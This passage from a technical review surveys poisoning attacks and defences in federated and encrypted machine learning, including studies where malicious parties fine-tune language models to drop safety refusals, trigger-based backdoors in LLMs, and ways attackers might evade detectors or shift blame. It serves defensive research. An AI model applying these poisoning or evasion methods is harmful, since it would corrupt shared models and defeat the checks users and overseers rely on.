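One response is to give the server a small set of records that everyone trusts. *FLTrust* (2020) introduced a well-known version of this. In each round, the server trains on a clean "root" set of about 100 records, then scores each party's update by how closely its direction matches that of the server's own update. The score is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and negative for opposing directions. The server discards updates with negative scores, rescales the rest to the length of its own update and averages them,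 weighted by their scores.

This stops an attacker from reversing the training or dominating it with a huge update, but it is less effective against a mostly honest update. If an attacker adds a harmful part half as long as its honest update, at right angles to both that update and the server's, its score falls by only 11%.

*FLTrust* proves a limit on the damage any number of attackers can do, but the proof assumes a strongly convex loss and that the root set and the parties' data come from the same distribution. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of root records and grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a network with millions of parameters and 100 root records, the theorem guarantees little. The paper also designs an attack against its own rule, but that attacker pushes the joint update as far off course as possible and doesn't try to keep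 the model useful.

BANT, a more recent rule from *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025), weights each update by how much it lowers the loss on the server's trusted records. If three updates lower the loss by 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 and a fourth raises it, their weights for that round are 60%, 30%, 10% and zero. The rule also carries over part of the weights from earlier rounds. It needs only one reliably honest participant, which can be the server itself, rather than an honest majority. But it assumes that honest participants have similar data, and the bound on its error grows as their data differ more.

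Molodtsov and colleagues designed BANT against attackers who try to disrupt training. An attacker who still helps the others also lowers the loss on the trusted records, so BANT gives that attacker a positive weight.

The best evidence against a strict conflict between robustness and learning is in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026). Its rule, Grad-BANT, favours updates that point in the same direction as the gradient on the server's trusted records. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on 100 trusted images alone reached at most 28.7% accuracy. When the server used 100 trusted images to check updates from ten parties, the joint model reached 84.4%, even though six of the ten had reversed the order of their labels. A server can therefore recognise crude attacks with far too little data to train a good model, although Raynal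 and Troncoso argue that a server with enough data to judge updates well could train the model itself.

The 84.4% was the peak accuracy during training, and accuracy had fallen to 68.3% by the last round. With 1,500 trusted images, the final accuracy was 83.5%. How many classes the images covered mattered more than how many images there were. When the 1,500 images came from only five of the ten classes, accuracy peaked at 82.8% but ended at 63.6%. With two classes it never exceeded 16.0%, which fits Raynal and Troncoso's argument about data that a party has never seen.

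Shestakov and colleagues also compared rules under different attacks. The table gives the best accuracy when six of ten parties were malicious. In the ALIE attack, the attackers know the honest updates and send the average of those updates with a small shift, so that the false updates stay within the range of the honest ones.

| Rule | Trusted records | No attack | Reversed labels | ALIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
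| Plain averaging | No | 91.7% | 27.6% | 14.5% |
| FLTrust | Yes | 76.7% | 70.4% | 10.0% |
| Zeno, an older behaviour rule | Yes | 91.9% | 36.1% | 10.1% |
| Grad-BANT | Yes | 91.0% | 86.2% | 53.9% |

Under ALIE, Grad-BANT reached only 53.9%, while three other methods in the comparison stayed above 86%. The release rule allows results like Grad-BANT's. The parties in this test had several thousand images each and would probably have done better alone. But a participant with only 500 images, enough to reach 43.9% in the tests of training alone, would gain ten points from the attacked model and not notice the 37 points the model had lost. The attackers in these experiments were all trying to do as much damage as they could, rather than aiming for such a result.

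### Who supplies the trusted records

A single company that runs the training may find clean records easily. The provider in *Federated Art Chase* (2026) had already trained the first stage of its model on clean images, so it could keep 1,000 of them as a root set. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) proposes another rule that needs a root set, and suggests using data an institution already owns or collecting a few records with consent and checking them by hand.

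Competitors may have no neutral party to supply the trusted records. If each competitor contributes some of them, the attacker does too, and it can falsify its share. If the attacker learns what the others contributed, it can make its updates do well on those records.

The set must also resemble all the parties' data. *XFED* (2026) found that a root set biased towards certain classes lowered FLTrust's accuracy even without an attack, and made attacks more harmful. Molodtsov and colleagues criticise earlier methods for requiring a sample of every party's data, which they consider unrealistic and bad for privacy. Small groups are easily missed. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random set of 100 records has a 37% chance of containing none of its members. The server could include more records from groups it wants to protect, but it would have to guess which ones an attacker might choose.

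### Relying on an honest majority

Another reply is that a party doesn't need to know the task if it can trust most of the others, as it can when only one bank in ten is malicious. It can judge each update against the others, as Multi-Krum does, instead of relying on its own knowledge. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) analyses a broad class of such rules, including the median and the trimmed mean, and requires attackers to make up less than half of the parties.

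But an honest majority offers less protection when the honest parties' data differ. In Raynal and Troncoso's test with such data, having 18 honest parties out of 20 was not enough to protect them. SelfishAttack, whose attackers did need the victims' models to stay useful, also succeeded against robust rules when 14 of the 20 parties were honest.

It is hard to tell which recent rule protects best. Pravija Raj and colleagues note that studies' results are difficult to compare because they use different datasets, attacks and measures, and divide the data differently.

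A much better guarantee is possible in a simpler setting. In *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*, Christiano (2016) gives an algorithm for many users who repeatedly decide which of several experts to follow. Adding users never makes the others' results significantly worse, even if the added users are malicious and far outnumber the honest ones. When all users are honest and have similar tastes, the algorithm does as well as pooling their data. These users choose from a fixed list of experts and keep learning how good the advice was, so they soon notice bad recommendations. A hospital that adopts a neural network must choose among vastly more possible models, and may not learn for years which diagnoses were wrong.

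## Encrypted training: limiting and tracing a party nobody can inspect

Checking updates requires seeing them, but competitors may refuse to show theirs because an update can reveal a lot about the records used to compute it. Cryptography lets the parties train jointly without showing their data to anyone. It also prevents most inspection, so defences have to limit how much harm each party can do or identify the culprit afterwards.

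### What secure computation guarantees

In secure multi-party computation, several servers compute on data that none of them can read. Each party splits every number into random-looking shares and sends one share to each server. To split the number 50 among three servers, a bank could pick 731 and 402 at random and make the third share 917. The shares add up to 2,050, and keeping only the last three digits gives 50. Any two of the shares reveal nothing about the 50. To add two secret numbers, each server adds the shares it holds. To multiply them, the servers usually have to exchange messages, which makes training slow.

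If enough of the servers are honest, they learn only the agreed output, and that output is correct for the inputs they received. The trusted server in the 2018 study offers similar guarantees through hardware. Neither approach checks whether the records are true. Cryptographers define security by comparing a protocol with an imaginary trusted helper that accepts whatever the parties submit and runs the agreed program on it. If a bank submits 300 false rejections, the helper trains on them, so a protocol that also trains on them counts as secure.

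Research on secure computation often does not address malicious inputs. *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) assumes well-formed inputs and, like related work, excludes attackers who forge data to extract private information. *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* warns that joint training under secure computation improves privacy but weakens robustness, because a malicious participant can covertly influence the model.

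Even the guarantee of a correct output depends on the protocol. A passively secure protocol assumes that corrupt participants follow the instructions and only try to learn secrets, while an actively secure one still works if they break the instructions. Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) found in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* that participants who break the rules of a passively secure protocol can tamper with the training itself, so they don't need false data.

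Active security prevents such tampering but is slower. *SafeNet* reports tests in which three servers needed 2.6 seconds per pass over the data to train a simple model with passive security, and 32.5 seconds with active security. Adding a fourth server cut the active-security time to 5.3 seconds.

### One vote for each party

Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, who developed *SafeNet*, first attacked ordinary encrypted training. Ten parties trained a joint model on Fashion-MNIST, and one of them added 100 T-shirt pictures, each with a small mark and the label "trousers". The joint model then labelled every marked T-shirt in the test as trousers. On normal pictures it was 84.1% accurate, while the parties' local models averaged 71.7% on this dataset. A victim whose local model had average accuracy would therefore have accepted the joint model under the release rule.

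SafeNet avoids the problem by never training a single joint model:

1. Each party sets aside a tenth of its records for validation and trains a model on the rest.
2. It sends the model and the validation records to the servers as secret shares.
3. The servers test every model on everyone's validation records and exclude models whose accuracy is below a threshold.
4. For each new case, the remaining models vote, and the servers return the most common label.

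The test in step 3 does little against an attacker whose data are mostly genuine. In the paper's worked example, the threshold is only 30% accuracy, and a model trained on good records plus 100 false ones passes easily. The protection comes from the vote, because a party that falsifies all of its records or makes up its model's parameters still has only one vote.

The vote also shows how many malicious parties it would take to change a particular answer. Suppose 20 banks' models vote on a mortgage application, 14 to reject it and 6 to approve it. Switching three votes makes it 11 to 9, so the answer stays the same. Switching four produces a tie. The rejection is therefore certified against any three parties. In general, if the leading label has *a* votes and the next has *b*, the certificate covers

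⌈(*a* − *b*)/2⌉ − 1

parties, where the brackets mean rounding up. The certificate doesn't show that the answer is correct, since 14 honest models can all be wrong.

Chaudhari and colleagues also estimate how many malicious parties the vote can withstand overall. Suppose *t* of *m* parties are malicious and always vote for the wrong label, and each honest model is wrong with probability *p*. The expected number of wrong votes is *t* + *p*(*m* − *t*), which is less than half of all votes if

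*t* < *m*(1 − 2*p*) / (2(1 − *p*)).

With 20 parties, the vote can withstand seven attackers if honest models are wrong 20% of the time, but only three if they are wrong 40% of the time. The theorem assumes that honest models err independently, which is optimistic because a case that is hard for one model is often hard for the others.

The table shows how often attacks by a single party succeeded. In the targeted attacks, the attacker chose 100 test images in advance and trained on them with wrong labels. Images counted as easy if another model had classified them correctly with high confidence, and as hard if that model had low confidence on them.

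| Dataset | Attack | Success against pooled training | Success against SafeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 20 parties | Backdoor | 100% | 4% |
| MNIST, 20 parties | Easy images | 83% | 1% |
| MNIST, 20 parties | Hard images | 90% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 parties | Backdoor | 100% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 parties | Easy images | 100% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 parties | Hard images | 100% | 32% |

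SafeNet would have misclassified some of the hard images without any attack, but one vote matters most in hard cases. Suppose ten honest banks and one attacker vote on good applicants from a minority, and each honest model independently rejects 20% of them. If the eleventh bank were honest, the majority would wrongly reject 1.2% of these applicants. An attacker who always votes to reject raises this to 3.3%. If each honest model rejects 40% of them, the attacker raises the figure from 25% to 37%. An attack on a group that every bank knows poorly can therefore do substantial harm.

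The guarantee is also weak on difficult tasks. On CIFAR-10, with ten parties, SafeNet was 62.8% accurate. It was both correct and certified against one malicious party on 51.9% of the images, and against two on 39.8%. The average local model was 54.0% accurate, so the guarantee alone would not give a party a reason to join. Actual attacks may well do less damage, because the certificate allows the malicious parties to differ from image to image.

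### What is lost without a joint model

SafeNet takes much less time and traffic to train, because each party trains its own model without encryption. On four actively secure servers, ten passes of encrypted training over the Fashion-MNIST data would take nearly four hours and 2.8 terabytes of traffic. SafeNet took six minutes and 76 gigabytes. Its predictions are slower, at 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5, because the servers must run ten models instead of one. If the parties all start from the same pretrained model and retrain only its last layer, a prediction takes 1.6 times as long as with a single model, but the parties must then trust whoever made the pretrained model.

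Voting preserved most of the gain from pooling when the parties' data were fairly similar. On CIFAR-10, training on the combined data reached 65% accuracy, about two points more than SafeNet. Weak models can also do well together if they make different errors. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, 100 local models, each trained on one person's handwriting, had an average accuracy of 54.1%, but their vote was right 79.2% of the time.

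However, voting can't pool examples that are too few for any one party to learn from. If ten hospitals each have five cases of a rare disease, a model trained on all 50 might learn to recognise it, while ten models trained on five each might all miss it. If only one of ten banks has seen a new kind of fraud, its model would be outvoted nine to one. SafeNet would therefore probably lose much of the gain that Roth and colleagues found in their simulation.

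When Chaudhari and colleagues divided Fashion-MNIST so unevenly that many parties had data from only a few of the classes, the models averaged only 17% accuracy on the shared validation records, and the protection against attacks failed. They advise against using SafeNet in such cases. Because SafeNet trains quickly, the parties can discover the problem early and switch to ordinary encrypted training, but that would expose them to poisoning again.

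### Tracing an error back to a party

If the parties do train a single model on everyone's records, they can still investigate when it makes a suspicious error. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues trace an attack to individual training records by repeatedly setting aside groups of innocent ones. *UTrace* does something similar for encrypted training but identifies only the responsible party, because scores for individual records could reveal private information.

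Camel, an earlier system for encrypted training, approximately removes each party's data from the model in turn and checks whether the error disappears. This can fail if two parties hold the same false records, because the model can still learn the error from the other party. Retraining from scratch without the suspect's data doesn't help either. *UTrace* proves that if a single model can fit both the honest data and the false data as well as possible, the best models are the same whatever the proportions of the two, so removing one of several copies of the false data doesn't change which models are best.

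UTrace instead looks for the training records that led the model to make the error. It uses gradients, which show which changes to the model's parameters would make a given label more likely for a given record.

1. During training, the servers save the model at regular intervals, 50 times in the CIFAR-10 tests. Each time, they compute a gradient for every training record. To save space, they use only the last layer of the network and compress each gradient to 64 numbers.
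2. When someone reports an error, the servers compute the gradient for that case with the wrong label, at each saved stage.
3. They compare each training record's gradient with the gradient for the error using cosine similarity, as FLTrust does with updates.
4. They multiply each similarity by the learning rate at that stage, which sets how far the model moved at each step, and add up the results to get the record's score.
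5. A party's score is the average of its *k* highest-scoring records. On CIFAR-10, *k* was 32.
6. The servers rank the parties by score and accuse those above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that ordinary errors by honestly trained models would lead to accusations against only 0.1% of honest parties.

In symbols, if *z* is a training record, *e* the reported error, *gₜ* a gradient at stage *t* and *ηₜ* the learning rate, the record's score is

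*I*(*z*, *e*) = Σₜ *ηₜ* × cos(*gₜ*(*z*), *gₜ*(*e*)).

Step 5 stops an attacker from hiding false records among useful ones. Suppose 50 of a party's 5,000 records are false, and false records score 0.9 while genuine ones score 0.1. The party's overall average is 0.108, barely above an honest party's 0.1, but the average of its 32 highest-scoring records is 0.9. With only eight false records, the top-32 average would be 0.3, which would be harder to distinguish from that of an honest party with a few unusual records.

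### How often the culprit was found

The researchers tested ten attacks on images, text and malware. The table shows the share of malicious parties that UTrace and the removal method each accused in the four standard attacks on CIFAR-10, with ten parties. Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent slightly alter images but leave their labels correct. Witches' Brew causes an error on one chosen image, and Sleeper Agent plants a backdoor.

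| Attack | False records in total | UTrace, 1 malicious party | UTrace, 4 malicious parties | Removal, 1 malicious party | Removal, 4 malicious parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with wrong labels | 2,500 | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Errors on a small group | 1,000 | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew | 500 | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 500 | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

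The removal method sometimes did better, but on the ordinary backdoor it also accused up to 2.5% of honest parties. Attackers who planned for it could evade it by adding random labels to the backdoored records. With one malicious party, this cut the removal method's success rate to 22.1%, while UTrace still accused the malicious party 99.5% of the time.

Attacks on a small group most resemble the contamination attack. A single attacker would have had roughly 1,000 false records among about 5,000, and UTrace usually caught it even though most of its data was genuine. When the same 1,000 records were spread over four parties, about 95% of each party's data was genuine, and UTrace accused only 24% of these parties. Each still had far more than 32 false records, so dilution is probably not the main reason UTrace missed so many. A more likely reason is that the threshold applies to standardised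 scores, and four high scores among ten stand out less than one does.

The ranking was much more reliable than the accusations. With four malicious parties, the highest-ranked party was almost always malicious in the attack on a small group, and always in the Witches' Brew tests, where UTrace produced no accusations. The ranking would therefore help an investigator who already suspected poisoning decide whom to examine first. But it can't show that poisoning occurred, because some party ranks first even when the error is an ordinary mistake.

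With 20 parties, eight of them malicious, UTrace identified 60.2% of the malicious ones in the attack on a small group but only 43.2% in the ordinary backdoor attack. The best *k* depends on the attack, which nobody knows in advance. With four of ten parties malicious, raising *k* from 32 to 64 reduced the share of malicious parties identified in the backdoor attack from nearly all to less than 40%, while a *k* of 256 worked best for the attack on a small group.

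Malicious parties in every CIFAR-10 test had an average of at least about 125 false records each, so the results don't show how well UTrace would find a party with only a handful. The parties also had nearly identical mixes of classes, so the 0.1% rate of false accusations might not hold for an honest bank that alone had seen a certain type of fraud. That bank might well score highest whenever the model wrongly flagged a similar payment.

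UTrace also works only if someone recognises an error as suspicious. A rejected mortgage applicant may never learn that the rejection was wrong. Attacks that lower accuracy slightly across all cases, such as FMPA and FedSA, cause many errors that look like those of any imperfect model. The researchers didn't test UTrace against such attacks.

### The cost of keeping evidence

Tracing requires a lot of computing before anything goes wrong. For CIFAR-10, computing and compressing the gradients took 374 hours on passively secure servers and 1,372 hours, or 57 days, on actively secure ones. The removal method took about twice as long, which is roughly the time needed to train the model again.

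Each investigation then took 44–48 seconds with passive security and 187–217 seconds with active security when the servers shared a fast local network. Over a simulated long-distance connection, it took about 1¾ hours with passive security and 6¼ hours with active security. The parties don't need to supply their records again, so UTrace can work even if they have deleted them.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) uses short cryptographic receipts to link training, predictions and later audits, so that a party can't give the auditor a clean dataset in place of the one it trained on. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for identifying malicious parties after an attack.

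Competitors could also abuse the tracing. UTrace assumes that whoever reports an error is honest, but a company could report a doctored case to incriminate a rival, or submit so many cases that the servers can't keep up. The UTrace paper suggests adding cryptographic commitments to guard against this, but the system doesn't include them.

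## Joint fine-tuning of language models: safety lost while usefulness holds

Every wrong answer from a classifier lowers its accuracy, if only slightly, but a language model has no single measure of accuracy. Companies usually judge a language model by how helpful its answers are or how well it does a task, and neither score necessarily changes when the model stops refusing dangerous requests. A party that tests only for usefulness could therefore accept a joint model that helps people commit crimes.

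### What the parties share

Few companies can train a language model from scratch, so most start from a published one and fine-tune it on pairs of instructions and responses. They usually leave the model's own parameters alone and train a small set of added weights, most often by a method called LoRA. Let *W* be one of the model's weight matrices, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The party learns a matrix *B* with 4,096 rows and 32 columns and a matrix *A* with 32 rows and 4,096 columns. The fine-tuned model then uses

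*W* + *s* × *BA*

in place of *W*, where *s* is a constant. *A* and *B* together hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in *W*.

In joint fine-tuning, only these added weights pass between the parties and the server, as *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes.

### Three malicious parties out of ten

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack that needs only data poisoning. Honest parties train on ordinary conversations, which include some refusals of harmful requests. Malicious parties use the same training procedure on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. An attacker can easily get such data by extracting them from public safety datasets or having another language model write them.

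The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B for 100 rounds. Each of the ten parties had 500 examples, and three randomly chosen parties took part in each round. Three of the ten were malicious, and all of their examples were harmful.

Ye and colleagues then gave the joint model a standard set of harmful requests and scored its safety in several ways. The Rule score is based on a search for set phrases in the answers. MD-Judge is a language model that classifies each answer as safe or unsafe. They measured helpfulness with the opening questions of MT-Bench, a test of general ability in which a language model grades the answers out of ten. The table gives each score without and with the attack.

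| Honest parties' data | Attackers' data | Rule | MD-Judge | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails (public) | 82.9% → 49.8% | 66.2% → 26.0% | 4.19 → 4.14 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Written by a model | 82.9% → 43.3% | 66.2% → 11.4% | 4.19 → 4.19 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails (public) | 79.0% → 38.7% | 43.3% → 12.3% | 4.75 → 4.54 |
| WildChat | Written by a model | 79.0% → 30.6% | 43.3% → 5.8% | 4.75 → 4.40 |

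Safety fell by 31 to 55 percentage points, depending on the data and the measure, while helpfulness fell by at most 0.35 points out of ten. The pattern was the same for Mistral-7B, whose Rule score fell from 89.8% to 45.8% while helpfulness fell from 5.26 to 5.15. With WildChat and BeaverTails, a single malicious party among ten cut the Rule score from 79.0% to 54.8%.

On WildChat, the honest model scored 79.0% for safety by the Rule score but only 43.3% by MD-Judge, so by the second measure it answered most harmful requests unsafely even without an attack. One reason may be that Ye and colleagues started from a version of Llama2 without safety training, so the model had to learn to refuse from the honest parties' conversations. It learned this fairly weakly, and the attack overcame it. As with contamination accuracy, the size of the drop in the safety score is more informative than its level.

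### Would a party accept the attacked model?

Under the release rule, a party would compare the joint model's helpfulness with that of a model it fine-tuned alone. Ye and colleagues include a bar chart of scores for a model trained by one party, but they don't give the numbers or test a release rule. It is therefore unclear how much a party gained from joining or whether it would have accepted the attacked model.

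The attack reduces helpfulness too little for the rule to be of much use, though. On LMSYS-Chat with model-written attack data, helpfulness did not fall, so any gain from honest pooling would have left the other parties better off. In the worst case for the attacker, the gain had to exceed 0.35 points. A party would struggle to notice even that loss, because the honest models that Ye and colleagues trained on WildChat had helpfulness scores ranging from 4.36 to 4.75 across seven aggregation rules.

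Damage to a small group still lowers average accuracy a little. But MT-Bench questions cover subjects such as writing, mathematics and programming, and include no harmful requests. The damage affects none of these questions, so a model could score well however badly its safety was damaged.

A task score was only slightly more sensitive to the attack. In another experiment, where half of each honest party's examples were about programming, the attack lowered the share of test problems the joint model solved from 17.1% to 14.6%, a drop of four problems out of 164. The MD-Judge safety score fell from 42.1% to 7.5%.

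### Why robust aggregation missed the attack

Ye and colleagues tried six alternatives to averaging, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. In the four settings in the table above, the best of the six raised the MD-Judge score by only 1.7 to 5.4 points. The Rule score rose more in some settings, by up to 15 points, and one method raised it by 21 when there were two attackers instead of three. (The paper's abstract puts the largest improvement at 4 points, which doesn't match its tables.) None of the six methods came close to restoring the honest model's safety.

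Ye and colleagues explain this by noting that honest and malicious parties both train the model to follow instructions and answer in detail, although the malicious parties' instructions are harmful. Their updates therefore push the model in largely the same direction, whereas a party that labels cats as dogs pulls it in the opposite direction from everyone else. When the researchers compared ten parties' updates, the four malicious ones did not stand out, and the Krum defense gave no weight to two of the honest parties.

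The main test was also unusually hard for these rules. Each round draws three of the ten parties at random, and in 18% of rounds most of those drawn are attackers, so no median can protect the model. Krum's guarantee requires at least five updates per round to withstand even one attacker. But the rules did little better in tests with 50 and 100 parties, and later results with newer models were similar.

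### Repairing the model after training

Since the server could not find the attackers, Ye and colleagues repaired the finished model by fine-tuning it for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples, a mixture of ordinary answers and safe answers to harmful requests. These came from an existing dataset, from another language model, or from the damaged joint model, which wrote safe answers when reminded that a request was dangerous. The table shows MD-Judge scores, with helpfulness in brackets.

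| Honest parties' data, attackers' data | No repair | Existing dataset | Another model | Joint model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 26.0% (4.14) | 44.2% (4.11) | 84.2% (4.23) | 72.9% (3.73) |
| LMSYS-Chat, model-written | 11.4% (4.19) | 34.3% (4.19) | 83.1% (4.18) | 72.7% (3.89) |
| WildChat, BeaverTails | 12.3% (4.54) | 17.5% (4.85) | 82.1% (4.33) | 57.7% (4.39) |
| WildChat, model-written | 5.8% (4.40) | 13.3% (4.61) | 72.5% (4.13) | 62.1% (4.33) |

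Repair worked best with examples from another model, which left the attacked model safer than an honest joint model without repair. But the same examples also raised the honest WildChat model's safety from 43.3% to 74.6%, so it is fairer to compare the models after both are repaired. The attack then made little difference to safety.

On WildChat, this repair lowered helpfulness by as much as the attack had in one setting and by somewhat less in the other. Scores fell from 4.54 to 4.33 and from 4.40 to 4.13. A party that chose between the attacked and repaired models by helpfulness alone would pick the attacked model, which is unsafe.

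The repair doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker, and any party, including the attacker, could do it to its own copy. FedThief's attackers needed an elaborate method to keep a better model than their victims, but here 1,000 examples would probably be enough. The repair works only against damage the defender has thought of. Examples of refusals are unlikely to correct a model that, for example, quietly recommends one company's products.

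### Newer models and a trained detector

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the results for Llama3.1-8B when honest parties had LMSYS-Chat data and attackers had BeaverTails data. Helpfulness was graded by a different model from the one Ye and colleagues used, so the two papers' helpfulness scores are not comparable.

| Malicious parties out of ten | Rule | MD-Judge | Helpfulness |
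|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 75.8% | 2.72 |
| 2 | 60.8% | 20.8% | 3.18 |
| 3 | 51.7% | 14.8% | 3.18 |
| 4 | 43.3% | 7.3% | 3.28 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 7.7% | 3.34 |

Here helpfulness rose as safety fell, so any party that would have accepted the honest model based on its helpfulness score would also have accepted the attacked one. Some of the rise may be due to chance, since a second honest result on the same conversations was 2.90. With WildChat, however, two attackers lowered helpfulness from 4.17 to 3.78.

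Seven robust aggregation rules again failed. With three attackers, the best rule raised the MD-Judge score from 14.8% to 20.6% on LMSYS-Chat, and none raised it on WildChat.

Tao and colleagues found a way to recognise the malicious updates. Before joint training begins, the server trains a logistic regression on updates already labelled as honest or malicious. This detector estimates the probability that an update is malicious, using only the change in the *B* matrices of the model's first layer. During joint training, the server converts these probabilities into a trust weight *wᵢ* for each party. If party *i* trained on *nᵢ* examples, its update counts in proportion to *nᵢ* × *wᵢ*. The server skips any round in which average trust is too low.

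The detector can tell the updates apart, although Ye and colleagues could not, because it learns from labelled examples which small differences matter. Ye and colleagues compared whole updates without knowing what a malicious one looks like.

Tao and colleagues calculated trust in three ways. One scores the update that a party sends at the end of its local training, and another scores every step of that training. In the third, each party also trains a "shadow" set of added weights, which is used only for detection and never enters the joint model. If the detector flags a share *ρ* of the shadow's training steps, the party's trust is (1 − *ρ*)^*η*, where *η* sets how severe the penalty is. With *η* = 2, a party with half its steps flagged keeps a quarter of its weight, and one with 90% flagged keeps 1%.

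With three in ten participants attacking, the shadow version brought the MD-Judge safety score back to 77.1% on LMSYS-Chat and 51.4% on WildChat, close to the honest models' 75.8% and 53.9%. Helpfulness was slightly higher than under plain averaging. Scoring the final update gave 66.0% and 54.8% on the same two datasets.

These results are much better than any robust aggregation rule achieved, but they rely on two assumptions about the attacker. The first is that the attack resembles examples the defender already has, so a new kind of harm could get past the detector. The second is that each party follows the protocol when it trains its own shadow weights. A malicious party could instead train them on honest conversations and train its real update on harmful ones. Scoring the final update is harder to cheat this way, because that update is the one the server averages.

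### A fixed number of false records

Most of the attacks so far depend on what share of the pool is false, which gives large pools some protection. If an attack needs 5% of the pool to be false, a company that supplies 1% cannot carry it out alone.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that some attacks needed about the same number of poisoned documents as models and their training data grew. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and otherwise behaved normally, but 100 documents weren't enough for any of them. The largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so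 the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's.

The study's second set of experiments is closer to joint fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Whether this worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples and little on whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at every dataset size. By the formula they fitted to these results, a dataset 100 times larger requires about 17% more poisoned examples for the same success rate.

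This makes poisoning more feasible for a small contributor. Suppose a company supplies 1,000 of the 100,000 examples in a pool. To poison 5% of the pool, it would need 5,000 false examples, five times as many as it contributes. If 90 are enough, it needs to falsify only 9% of its data. Those 90 would be 0.09% of the pool, too few to affect any average score. Recruiting more honest parties wouldn't dilute the attack much, and it would increase everyone's gain from joining, making them more willing to accept the result.

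Anthropic notes that the models trained from scratch learned a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and that it is unclear whether the finding holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as writing insecure code. In Souly and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, later training on 100 corrective examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, although they point out that earlier work found that backdoors survived safety training in larger models.

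An attack without a trigger may still depend on the share of false data, because honest examples train the model to refuse similar requests. But a small share can be enough. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when 5% of the examples in ordinary fine-tuning by one party were harmful, 94–96% of harmful requests succeeded. A defence designed to preserve safety reduced this only to 84–88%. In joint training, one of ten parties contributing equal amounts of data could supply that 5% by making half of its own examples harmful.

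Souly and colleagues also mixed all the examples into a single dataset, as a server that pools the parties' data would. In federated learning, one party's false examples affect only its own update, which the server then averages with the others.

### Triggers that honest parties bring in

This averaging seems to matter a lot. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) had ten parties jointly fine-tune two seven-billion-parameter models to answer trivia questions. Some training examples contained a trigger, either a common word such as "Firstly" or a meaningless string, and taught the model to give the attacker's answer.

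When 10% of every party's examples carried a trigger, the attack succeeded 93–99.5% of the time, and accuracy on normal questions barely changed. At 2% it still succeeded more than 70% of the time. But when only one party in ten had poisoned data, at the same 10% rate, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. With four such parties it succeeded more than 60% of the time. Four parties with 10% poisoned examples bring in twice as many as ten parties with 2%, yet the attack did no better, so spreading the examples widely seems to help it. (In *Federated Art Chase*, which used an image model, a backdoor's strength followed the amount of poisoned data that reached the average, not the share of malicious parties.)

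The result with less than 1% of all the data poisoned suggests that a few hundred false examples are less dangerous in federated learning than when the data is pooled on one server. It doesn't show that one malicious participant in ten is harmless, because that participant can poison far more than 10% of its own data.

Robust aggregation also worked better here than against Ye and colleagues' attack. Krum and FreqFed, which checks the updates for unusual frequency patterns, kept the attack's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half the parties had poisoned data, but lowered accuracy by 1–2%. Both defences failed once more than half the parties had poisoned data, because poisoned updates were then the norm.

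Zhao and colleagues assume that every party is honest and that the poisoned examples come from public or crowdsourced data. A competitor could exploit this route by publishing poisoned text where its rivals collect theirs, instead of falsifying its own records. The rivals would then bring the trigger into joint training themselves. The competitor's own updates would be clean, and tracing the error would lead to the victims. Checking updates late in training would also help little, because the poisoned examples stop changing the model once it has learned the trigger, and the affected parties' updates start to resemble everyone else's.

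*ProtegoFed* (2026) defends against triggers by having the parties look for poisoned examples in their own data, with help from information shared across the group. This suits honest parties with contaminated sources, but a saboteur could keep its poisoned examples. *FedGraph* (2026), also a defence against triggers, changes how the server combines the updates. Its tests include triggers split between the instruction and the user's input, which a search for a single suspicious phrase could easily miss.

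## What the attacks are measured against

Whether an attack has harmed a victim depends on what model the victim would have had otherwise. For each study, researchers therefore have to choose a baseline model to compare with the attacked one and a measure of harm, such as accuracy or a safety score. Their choices differ so much that most of the published figures can't be compared directly.

### Three baselines

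Let *V* be all the victims' records and *Vᵢ* those of victim *i*. Let *A* be the records the attacker would have supplied if it were honest, and *A′* the records it actually supplies. Write acc(*S*) for the accuracy of a model trained on the records *S*. The attacked joint model can then be compared with three others:
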